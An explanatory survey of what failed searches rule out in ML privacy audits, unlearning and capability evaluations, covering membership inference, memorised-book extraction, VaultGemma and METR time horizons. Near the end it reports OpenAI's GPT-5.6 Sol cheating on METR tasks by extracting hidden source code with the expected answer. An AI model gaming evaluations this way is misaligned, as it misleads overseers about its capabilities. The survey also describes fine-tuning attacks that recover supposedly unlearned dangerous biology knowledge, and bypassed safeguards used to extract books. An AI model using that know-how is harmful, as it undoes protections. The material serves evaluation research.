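SELENA trains several models on overlapping parts of the data, then trains a final model to copy, for each image, only the answers of models that were not trained on it. Its designers proved that these answers leak nothing about an image if an attacker queries only that image. However, if a mislabelled image has a near-duplicate, models trained on the mislabelled image can pass on its wrong label when they answer for the duplicate. The attack caught 14% of mislabelled canaries without duplicates and 53% of those with them. SELENA's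 designers had thought such pairs unlikely in practice, but Aerni and colleagues found some in the standard photograph collection.

The tenfold figure reflects both a better attack and a set of records that are harder to protect, so it does not mean that the typical record is ten times as exposed as people thought. It matters most to people with unusual records, whom a privacy defence should also protect.

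Aerni and colleagues found that informal defences leaked at least 5.5 times as much as DP-SGD with similar accuracy. They had added so little noise to DP-SGD that its proved ε was above 100 million, which guarantees nothing in practice. They knew of no attack on a finished DP-SGD model that beats LiRA, but a stronger future attack could narrow the gap.

### Membership inference on language models

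In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran five attacks on models with up to 12 billion weights. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that an attack ranks a random text from the training data (a member) above a random text from outside it (a non-member). An AUC of 0.5 is chance. No attack scored above 0.6, except on computer code. They attributed earlier, more impressive results to a faulty comparison between members and newer non-members.

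Duan and colleagues offered two explanations for the near-chance results. Language models are usually trained on each text about once, among billions of words, so they may memorise little of it. Members and non-members also overlap, and on average about a third of the seven-word sequences in the held-out Wikipedia articles appeared in the training data. But the attacks may also have been too weak, because training reference models like the targets would have cost too much.

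In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights, and ran a strong attack, LiRA, with 128 reference models per attack. With ordinary training, the attack's AUC reached 0.699 on a model with 85 million weights, clearly above the 0.5 expected by chance.

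The earlier negative finding partly held, though. On their largest model, Hayes and colleagues reached an AUC of only 0.553, about the same as Duan and colleagues' best result on theirs. The two teams attacked different models trained on different text, so this is not a strict retest. Increasing the number of reference models from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by just 0.2%, which suggests that more computing power would not help this attack much. Training on the same text more than once made models more vulnerable, which fits Duan and colleagues' explanation. When one small model went through half the data twice instead of all of it once, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744.

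Even when the attack worked on average, for many training records its chance of a correct identification was close to 50% and varied considerably with the random seed. Hayes and colleagues also could not extract the records they had identified. Of the 1,000 records that LiRA ranked as most likely to be members, 713 were members. The easiest of these to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. An auditor who tested only for extraction would have found nothing, even though the model leaks membership.

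Hayes and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on what weaker attacks can achieve, but the best possible attack could still do better than theirs. According to *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026), the need to train reference models remains the main obstacle to using the strongest attacks in routine audits. Most auditors of large commercial models will therefore have to use weaker attacks, and can expect them to miss some leakage.

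Retests can also show that an attack was less powerful than people thought. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that LiRA's advantage shrinks considerably when developers use standard techniques to prevent overfitting. LiRA's precision, the share of flagged records that really are members, also falls when few of the candidates are members. For example, an attack with a true-positive rate of 4% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% has a precision of 98% when half the candidates are members, but 29% when one in 100 is.

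### Unlearning that hides knowledge

After unlearning, a model may answer questions on the removed subject no better than chance. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether the knowledge was gone. They used eight methods to remove knowledge of dangerous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model whose weights are public. They saved eight versions for each method and added one public model, for a total of 65. They then tried 11 attacks, five that changed only the prompt and six that changed the model's weights or internal activity.

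The test used multiple-choice questions with four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The table gives accuracy for the best version from four of the methods, along with a measure of how well each model could still hold a conversation.

| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best attack that altered the model | Conversation score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
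| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Representation rerouting, the circuit-breaking technique from the previous section, did best overall at removing the knowledge while keeping the model useful. It cut accuracy from 70% to 26%, and the best prompt attack raised it only to 28%. An evaluator who could only write prompts would have had good reason to think the knowledge was gone. But the best attack that altered the model brought accuracy back to 66%, recovering 91% of the accuracy lost to unlearning.

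The most effective attacks fine-tuned the model on biology papers, using at most 128 examples and 16 training steps. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points. The papers might have taught the model new facts, but one step is far too little training to teach the subject from scratch. As with password-locked models, a few examples were enough because the model still had the knowledge.

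TAR was the only method that largely resisted fine-tuning, but it damaged the model so badly that the model often had trouble writing fluently. Che and colleagues tested only versions of one original model, so other models might behave differently.

Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) provide even clearer evidence in *Beyond forgetting* that the knowledge survives. Their method shifts a model's internal activity in a fixed direction when it processes dangerous material. With a random direction, accuracy on the biology questions fell from 64% to 27%. An optimised prompt raised it to only 30%, but fine-tuning raised it to 59% with five biology texts and to 58% with five cybersecurity texts. The model could not have learned virology from five cybersecurity texts, so it must already have known most of the answers.

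The choice of attack still mattered. When Dang and colleagues shifted the model's internal activity in a direction associated with truthfulness, fine-tuning on five biology texts left accuracy at 25%. An attack that cancelled the shift raised accuracy to 63%. This attack requires comparison with the original model, which the developer has but an outsider may not. A developer who tried only fine-tuning would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone.

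Researchers disagree about whether harmless training can undo unlearning. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge in Dang and colleagues' models. But *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows that fine-tuning on harmless data can bring back content the data doesn't contain, and attributes this to syntax. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a removed secret came back after one to three steps of training on the secret itself, but not after 50 steps on other material.

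Even *BLADE* (2026), which made a model forget material far more thoroughly than seven other methods did in one comparison, was less effective when its developers retrained the model on that material. This kind of test is harder to interpret, because any model will eventually learn a fact it is trained on.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, concludes that most gradient-based methods only suppress behaviour, and that removing knowledge from a large language model is still an open problem. Suppression can itself leak information. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) shows that an attacker can often work out from a model's answers which information its developer tried to remove. If a patient asked for their record to be removed, the model's answers might reveal that request even if they didn't reveal the record's contents.

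### Hacking and research scores that depended on the tester

In 2024, Meta used a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2 to test whether language models could find and exploit flaws in how programs use memory. No model came close to passing, according to SC Magazine's *Google framework helps LLMs perform basic vulnerability research*. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, then reran two of the benchmark's test sets with a framework called Naptime, which gives a model specialised tools and organises its work. The top score rose from 5% to 100% on buffer overflows, in which a program writes data past the end of the memory set aside for it, and from 24% to 76% on more advanced memory flaws.

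Glazunov and Brand used GPT-4 Turbo, a general-purpose model, and credit the framework's design for the improvement. The original 5% was far below what such models could do. The higher scores do not show that the models were dangerous, however. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google's Naptime Framework to Boost Vulnerability Research with AI* reports the Project Zero team's warning that real security research is much harder than these puzzles, which always contain a bug. The models may not have been dangerous, but Meta's low scores were poor evidence of that.

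A smaller discrepancy arose on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks. Anthropic measured a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 on some of these tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already measured 0.51 for the same model on the same tasks. Anthropic's score for the next version, Sonnet 3.7, was 0.24. The difference between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was therefore ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models. These models are long out of date, but the comparison shows how much a capability score can depend on who runs the test.

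### Models that never learned the material

Some negative findings have survived much tougher tests. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after removing text about dangerous biology from the training data. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training, discarding any that contained at least two terms from a keyword list. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests of other subjects.

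Before any tampering, the filtered models did about as badly on questions about dangerous biology as models that had learned the material and then undergone circuit breaking. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned both kinds of model on Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores did not change. The filtered models also substantially resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about dangerous biology, whereas existing safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

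Suppression probably leaves most of the knowledge in the weights and only changes how the model uses it. An attacker can then undo a small change and recover a large body of knowledge, including facts that the fine-tuning data never mentioned. If the model never saw the material, the attacker has to teach it, which takes enough good training data. O'Brien and colleagues think getting this data could become a serious obstacle, noting that the biology dataset they used and its companion datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

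Evaluators can use this difference. Gains that spread well beyond the topic of the fine-tuning data suggest that the model already had the knowledge.

Multiple-choice questions can make it hard to tell whether a model knows the subject or is using test-taking tricks. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original biology test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining questions, attacks on the filtered models' internal activity were still surprisingly effective. The same attacks failed when the models had to assess each answer without seeing the alternatives. The researchers suspect that the models had learned tricks for multiple-choice tests.

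A model that lacks dangerous knowledge can still use it when someone supplies it. The filtered models did well on biology questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences held when attackers used both fine-tuning and such a passage. Filtering may also do little to prevent behaviour that needs no specialised facts, such as writing abusive text.

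O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks give only a lower bound on what the strongest attack could recover, and that 10,000 steps is not much for a serious attacker. Their claim that the models lack the material is still stronger than one based on failed attacks alone, because the filtering is an independent reason to think the models never learned it.

### Why retests give no base rate

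These cases don't show that most negative findings are wrong, because researchers tend to retest findings they already doubt. Aerni and colleagues, for example, included self-supervised learning to illustrate how a standard attack can fail. They also left out several well-known defences because other researchers had already broken them, which biases their sample in the other direction.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 negative findings are wrong, and researchers retest the 40 they find most suspicious. If they overturn 30 of those, 75% of the retested findings were wrong, compared with only 10% of all the findings. Publication can exaggerate the difference, since a paper that reports breaking a well-known defence attracts more attention than one that reports failing to. When a retest also finds nothing, the original finding may still be wrong, because the retest is only another failed search.

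The evidence is most systematic for unlearning. Che and colleagues compared eight leading methods, and for every method that left the model useful, attacks recovered more than 30 percentage points of accuracy. Until someone has tested a new unlearning method by altering the model's weights, it is reasonable to assume that the method only hides knowledge. But the comparison used one original model and one subject, so it cannot give a failure rate for unlearning in general, let alone for privacy audits or capability tests. To estimate such a rate, researchers would have to choose published negative findings at random, retest each with a similar amount of effort, and report every result, which none of these studies did.

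## Searches for memorised text and facts in language models

When researchers look for a particular passage of training text, they can often calculate from the model's token probabilities how likely the search was to fail. This makes memorised text a good case for studying what a failed search rules out in a model that nobody has tampered with.

### Completing a passage from its opening

The standard test for memorised text, discoverable extraction, applies the first section's definition of extraction. Testers typically prompt the model with the first 50 tokens of a training passage and check whether its output exactly matches the next 50. When developers release a model, they often report the share of passages extracted this way. They usually use greedy decoding, so each passage gets one attempt and is counted as either extracted or not.

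*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) reports real cases of the problem described in the first section, where greedy decoding misses a passage that sampling often produces. In one case, greedy decoding on Pythia 12B, a model with public weights and training data, matched the training text for 36 tokens. The correct 37th token was the second most likely, so greedy decoding chose a different one and never returned to the training text. With sampling, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole passage on each attempt.

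The product formula from the first section gives this figure, with no more computation than the greedy test. Let p_z be the result for a passage z. Hayes and colleagues then apply the formula for repeated attempts and call a passage (n, p)-discoverably extractable if

1 − (1 − p_z)ⁿ ≥ p.

In words, n independent attempts must have at least a probability p of producing the passage at least once. Solving for n gives

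n ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − p_z).

For the passage with a 16.2% chance of success per attempt, the chance of at least one success is just over 50% in four attempts and 95% in 17.

Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 passages from emails at the energy company Enron. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from Pythia 2.8B. With sampling, the rate levelled off at 9.04% as they allowed more attempts. For Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. Greedy decoding also gave a misleading comparison between models. It extracted more from Pythia 1B than from GPT-Neo 1.3B, but sampling extracted more from GPT-Neo at every number of attempts.

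The greedy rate can also overstate how much memorised text a casual user would see. If a passage counts only when n attempts have at least a 50% chance of producing it, the sampling rate for Pythia 2.8B stays below the greedy rate until n passes 17.

The 9.04% is a maximum for one way of sampling, which considers only the 40 likeliest tokens at each step. If any token in a passage ranks lower than that, the passage can never appear. A different sampling rule or a longer opening might still produce it. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that the sampling method also matters in models that fill in masked tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Using more steps generally made exact recovery of training text more likely.

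### Whole books in open models

Averages over a training set can hide nearly complete copies of individual works. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers are known to have used for training. They moved a 100-token window through each book, about ten characters at a time, and calculated the probability that each model would reproduce the second half of the window when given the first. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%. A book's coverage is the share of its text in at least one extracted passage.

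Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had an extraction rate of only about 0.6% on randomly chosen passages from Books3, but its coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was about 96%, and it had memorised essentially all of *1984*. The table shows how coverage of two books changes as the minimum probability for counting a passage rises.

| Model | Book | Probability of at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
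|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The training data of all three models included Books3, so the presence of the books in the training data does not explain the differences. Size does not fully explain them either, because Llama 1 65B is nearly as large as Llama 3.1 70B. For *Harry Potter*, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few words of the first chapter, and it generated the entire book almost word for word.

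Cooper, Lemley and colleagues conclude that most of the models do not memorise most of the books, but add that this depends on their method of measurement. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was about 12.5% with 50-token openings and nearly 80% with 800-token openings. An auditor who used only the standard 50-token openings would have missed most of what the model had memorised of the book. For some other books, longer openings hardly raised coverage. The researchers treat their figures as a lower bound.

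### Books in commercial systems

Outsiders usually cannot see a commercial model's token probabilities, and chat models tend to reply to text instead of continuing it. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026) therefore had four commercial models from 2025 generate long texts and compared these with the original books. They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, they recovered 95.8% of the book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to bypass safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1, but not in the other two. Most of their experiments with other books recovered 10% or less.

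These figures cannot be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each one. GPT-4.1's figure was low, at 4.0%, because the model refused to continue after the first chapter. Ahmed and colleagues noticed that it sometimes complied with the same request later, and they recovered more text when they started afresh at each chapter and retried after refusals. The original figure therefore partly measured how soon the model refused. The researchers say that a refusal does not rule out that the model memorised the rest of the book, and they call their results a loose lower bound.

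The procedure failed at its first step on all four models for both *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published long after the models' training data ended, and *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel that is in Books3. The models almost certainly never saw the first novel and may well have seen the second, but the result was the same for both.

### When a match is only a good guess

Reports of successful extraction can also be misleading. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) disputes a paper that reported extracting large parts of copyrighted books from fine-tuned models. According to Cooper, the paper counted matches much shorter than researchers normally accept, used prompts that may have contained some of the text, and included no comparison with text the models had never seen. Cooper wrote the critique after current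 and prospective plaintiffs asked about using the paper as evidence in court.

*Extractable Memorization from First Principles* describes how to make the missing comparison. The tester collects N control passages that the model cannot have memorised but that resemble the candidate passages in source, format and length. The tester then scores all of them in the same way, for example by the probability that the model generates them. For a candidate s, the test calculates

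p-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1).

The tester claims memorisation only if this value is no higher than a false-positive rate chosen in advance. With 5,000 controls and a rate of 0.1%, a candidate must score higher than the fifth-highest control. If the candidate were another unseen passage from the same source, it would be equally likely to have any rank, so the tester would wrongly claim memorisation at most 0.1% of the time.

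This rule also applies to the first section's example of a model told to repeat a sentence. When Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues tried this with a chat model, it repeated 70.1% of passages from its training data and 70.6% of passages that were not in that data. The controls scored as high as the candidates, so the result is not evidence of memorisation.

The researchers applied the comparison to OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data. They used 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and, as controls, 5,000 from entries dated after the training data ended. With greedy decoding and continuations of only ten tokens, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages exactly. The false-positive rate, calculated from the controls, was 1.84%. Predictability alone would therefore produce about 24% of the apparent extractions, or roughly 92 out of 377, but the comparison cannot identify which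 ones.

For 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the single match among the controls had probably been in the training data. Longer passages are harder to reproduce from memory, but the difficulty of guessing them by chance rises much more. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues used sampling probabilities and fixed the false-positive rate at about 0.1%. After subtracting that rate, they found memorisation in 2.64% of the training passages with 50-token continuations, but only 1.06% with ten-token ones.

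The guarantee depends on how well the controls match the candidates. Newer Wikipedia entries may cover less familiar subjects, which could make them harder to predict and set the threshold too low. Similar mismatches have affected tests of membership inference on language models. Undetected overlap between the controls and the training data raises the threshold, so the test misses more.

### Memorised text that would never appear

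Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared each of four books in Llama 3.1 70B's training data with a later book by the same author. For example, they paired Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code* with *The Secret of Secrets*, which was published after the training data cutoff. They removed passages from the later books that quoted older text, such as lines from Edgar Allan Poe in a *Hunger Games* prequel. They then used the highest probability among the remaining passages as the threshold for the earlier book.

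The four thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, 31.3% of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* and effectively none of Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct*.

A 50-token passage can be evidence of memorisation even if the model gives it a probability of only 10⁻²¹. That probability corresponds to an average of about 38% per token, whereas an average of 20% would give about 10⁻³⁵. The passage is surprising if its probability is well above that of the highest-scoring passage in a comparable book the model has not seen.

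The thresholds are less reliable than the Wikipedia test, because each comes from one control book and has no guaranteed false-positive rate. In the earlier study by Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, one passage from a 2025 novel that was not in the model's training data reached a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶ when the opening was at least 200 tokens long. The thresholds do not carry over directly between that setup and the one with 50-token openings, but the result is a reason to put more trust in passages far above them. Much of the evidence comes from such passages. Even with the threshold raised by a factor of 100,000, 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* still counted as memorised.

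If a model produces a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹, someone would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once. At 1,000 attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues therefore argue that a passage should count as "extractable memorization" only if its probability is above the threshold and it is almost certain to appear within a realistic number of attempts. With a budget of 100,000 attempts, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* meets both conditions if only verbatim copies count, and 18.7% does if near-verbatim copies also count.

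A tester can support the claim "not extractable within this budget" by measuring the probability that the model produces a passage. If that probability is 10⁻²¹, the chance that 100,000 attempts would produce the passage is about one in ten quadrillion. Failed attempts alone are much weaker evidence. An outsider who sees 1,000 failures can conclude with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 0.3%, so the passage could still appear many times in 100,000 attempts.

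A claim that a passage is not extractable covers only the prompt and decoding method tested. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues mention a method that extracts low-probability passages with about as much computation as 20 samples. The earlier book study also notes that beam search, which follows several candidate continuations at once and keeps the most likely, sometimes extracts passages with a probability of around 0.1% in one attempt. A developer making such a claim should therefore test these methods as well as ordinary sampling.

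The same failures are not evidence that a passage was not memorised. A memorised passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would almost certainly not appear in 100,000 attempts, and neither would a passage with a probability of 10⁻³⁵ that the model had never seen, so the failures do not help to tell the two apart.

The distinction matters in court, because a model could infringe copyright either by producing a copy or by containing one. Lemley and Cooper describe two recent decisions on whether a model contains a copy. A Munich court found that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics, which also appeared in its outputs, while an English court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's images. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to treat a model as containing a copy only when extraction is straightforward. If courts do, evidence that a book is not extractable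 could decide a case even if the model has memorised the book. Such evidence is weaker support for a claim that a model protects privacy, since an attacker may be able to tell that a record was in the training data without extracting it.

### Whether a failure is evidence against memorisation

An auditor can use the figures for *The Da Vinci Code* to estimate how much a failed search should change their mind. The chance that the model has memorised the text at a random point in the book is 68.5%, if we accept the threshold for memorisation. If 100,000 attempts fail to produce that text, the chance falls only to about 64%, because most of the memorised text is too unlikely to appear in that many attempts. The failure rules out strong memorisation but provides almost no evidence about weaker memorisation.

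Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues say that missing the threshold in the matched comparison is not evidence against memorisation, because the model may have encoded the passage in a way that this prompt or decoding method does not bring out. Taken literally, this conflicts with the Bayesian account, since memorised passages clear the threshold more often than others and a miss therefore makes memorisation at least slightly less likely. An auditor cannot say how much less likely, because the test controls only false positives and how often it detects memorised passages is unknown.

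The Wikipedia results are equally consistent with the model having memorised 5% of the training passages or 50%. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 2.74% of the passages with 50-token continuations cleared the threshold. If the model had memorised 5%, the test must have detected about half of those, and missing the threshold would lower a passage's probability of being memorised from 5% to 2.4%. If it had memorised 50%, the test must have detected only about one in 20 of those, and a miss would lower the probability from 50% to 49%. So in practice the researchers' advice is sound unless someone has measured the test's power, for instance with planted passages.

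Reducing a score to whether it passes a threshold also discards information. Suppose that only ten of 5,000 unseen control passages score higher than a certain passage. A test with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would not flag the passage, because 0.2% of the controls score higher. But if training passages score that high more often than unseen ones, the score is still evidence of memorisation. The threshold helps avoid false accusations, but an auditor who wants to know how likely memorisation is should use the score itself.

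### Facts that a model ranks correctly but does not state

A model can also hold a fact without stating it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, studied this with about 1,700 questions on who made a product, wrote a book, released a record or married someone. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from a model and added the correct answer if it had not come up. They measured the model's knowledge of a fact as

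K = the share of (correct, incorrect) pairs of answers in which the correct one gets the higher score.

The scores can be external, such as the probability that the model generates an answer or that it outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is right. For internal scores, the researchers trained a simple classifier on other questions to predict from the model's internal activity whether an answer was correct. They say a model has hidden knowledge when the internal scores rank the answers better than any external score does.

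One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but B58 is also a BMW engine, and Google's Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. In 1,000 samples, the model produced "Volvo" but never the dataset's answer, "Volvo Buses". The classifier ranked both above every wrong answer.

Internal scores beat external ones for all three models and all four kinds of fact, with an average relative gap of 40%. The gap averaged 57% for Gemma but 14% for Llama 3 8B. The best external method was asking the model to judge an answer, so an evaluator without access to a model's internals can recover some of this knowledge by asking the model to judge candidate answers.

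For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. An evaluator could correctly conclude that the model rarely states the answer when asked that way, but concluding that the model lacks the fact would be riskier. For about one in eight of those questions (7.2% of all questions), the dataset's answer had a probability below 1%, yet the classifier ranked it above every wrong answer.

Some of these cases may not be hidden facts, because a correct answer can rank first by luck, especially when there are few wrong answers to rank it against. However, using the classifier to pick from the sampled answers gave an average accuracy of 23.7%, compared with 21.2% for greedy decoding. When Gekhman and colleagues added the correct answers that sampling had missed, accuracy rose to 32.0%, which shows that the classifier could recognise many answers that the models almost never produced.

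The three models were small, with seven to nine billion weights, and the researchers asked each question in only one way. A different wording might have brought out some of the missing answers. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), a later study of 13 models, supports this explanation. It found that the main obstacle to factual accuracy in frontier models is recalling facts, not storing them. Models mostly failed to recall rare facts and facts asked about in the reverse of the direction they were learned, and letting the models reason before answering helped. Wrong answers to direct questions are therefore weak evidence that a model lacks rare, dangerous knowledge.

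## How developers and evaluators report what they did not find

When a search finds nothing, most people learn of it from a sentence or two in a report on a new model. "We did not observe memorisation" describes the results of some tests, while the similar-sounding "the model does not memorise" is a claim about every possible attack. The table shows what an author claims with each of the usual wordings.

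| Wording | What the author is claiming | What would prove the author wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "We did not observe X" | The tests described ended without X | An overlooked case of X in those tests |
| "No detectable X" | The same, and the tests could have detected X above some level | Evidence that the tests miss X at that level |
| "At least X" | A lower bound | Evidence that the successes were not genuine |
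| "We cannot rule out X" | The evidence is compatible with X | A sound argument from the same evidence that X is absent |
| "The model does not reach X" | An upper bound that holds for every method within some limit | One genuine success |

Only the last wording gives the reader an upper bound. It is also the hardest to support, and developers sometimes use it when their evidence supports only one of the others.

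### A privacy test with a proof behind it

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion weights, trained with differential privacy from the start. For the technical report, *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) ran the standard extraction test, with 50-token openings and continuations, on about a million samples of the training data. They detected no memorisation, even counting near-copies that differed by up to 10%.

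Every Gemma model that Google had trained without differential privacy showed some memorisation on this kind of test. Those models serve as a positive control, so the zero is informative. By the rule of three, though, the true rate among such samples could still be as high as about three in a million. The training data contained 13 trillion tokens, enough for 12.7 billion sequences of 1,024 tokens. If the sample was representative, and we count one passage per sequence, the model could have memorised up to about 38,000 passages.

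Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues also give a proven privacy guarantee, with ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Suppose one training sequence contains a random ten-digit account number that appears nowhere else in the training data. Someone using a model trained without that sequence would have at most a 0.01% chance of finding the number in a million guesses. Training on the sequence can multiply this chance by at most e², or about 7.4, which raises it to about 0.07%. If the code matches the proof, this limit holds for every prompt and decoding method.

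The guarantee is much weaker for repeated text because it treats each copy as a separate record. Google's sampling could include a document up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources. Seven copies could change a probability by a factor of up to e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in a blog post that VaultGemma essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally provide one that occurs in many.

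In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested VaultGemma on 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. Each passage's opening has only one continuation in the Pile. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of the passages exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, a larger model that Google trained in a similar way but without differential privacy. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's figure rose to 9.8%.

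Diwan and colleagues could not see Google's training data and report no comparison with passages the models had never seen, so some of these completions may be good guesses. At least one completion, however, was the second half of a cryptographic hash, which is too random to guess. They also sent 200 prompts asking for people's contact details. Two answers matched real people, but Diwan and colleagues say this is not calibrated evidence of memorisation.

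Diwan and colleagues' results are compatible with both Google's test and its proof. Google's researchers sampled at random and found nothing in a million attempts, while Diwan's team looked where memorisation was most likely and found apparent cases in one passage out of 13. "No detectable memorisation" accurately described Google's test, but a reader who took it to mean that VaultGemma had memorised nothing would be wrong.

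Google has only the test for its other Gemma models. The measured rates have fallen from one generation to the next, which Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues attribute to changes in the models' design and training. If the rate for an ordinary Gemma model reached zero, Google could say it found nothing in a random sample, but it would have no proof covering the passages it did not test.

### A test that ran out of hard tasks

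No capability report has a proof like VaultGemma's behind it. The nearest thing to an upper bound is a set of tasks that the model fails, and evaluators are running short of those. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the model completes half the time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs a model about eight times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

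P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a human needs, h is the time horizon, and b describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. To locate h, the evaluator needs tasks on both sides of it.

In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only five of the 228 tasks were that long. At eight runs each, those five tasks would give 40 results. But runs of the same task tend to agree. If ρ = 0.5 in the correction for related prompts, the 40 results carry about as much information as nine independent ones.

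"At least" can mislead here because METR's 95% interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, so the data are compatible with a horizon well below 16 hours. METR used the phrase because it considers its measurements above 16 hours unstable and doesn't give precise estimates in that range. The statistical lower bound is 8.5 hours, but this depends on the statistical model behind the estimates, and METR (2026) found that most reasonable changes to that model would lower the recent ones.

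METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate of Sol's capabilities depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
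| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

When a model cheats on a task, the evaluator does not learn whether it could have solved the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a failure assumes that it could not. Discarding the attempts avoids that assumption, but it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The 11.3-hour figure would be too high if METR missed some of the cheating, so it is not a safe lower bound. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

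METR still concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, the highest level in the company's safety framework. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. This was reasonable, and METR was open about it, but outsiders cannot check scores that OpenAI shared privately. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR says it changed no conclusions because of OpenAI's review, but advises the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

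### Letting doubt trigger safeguards

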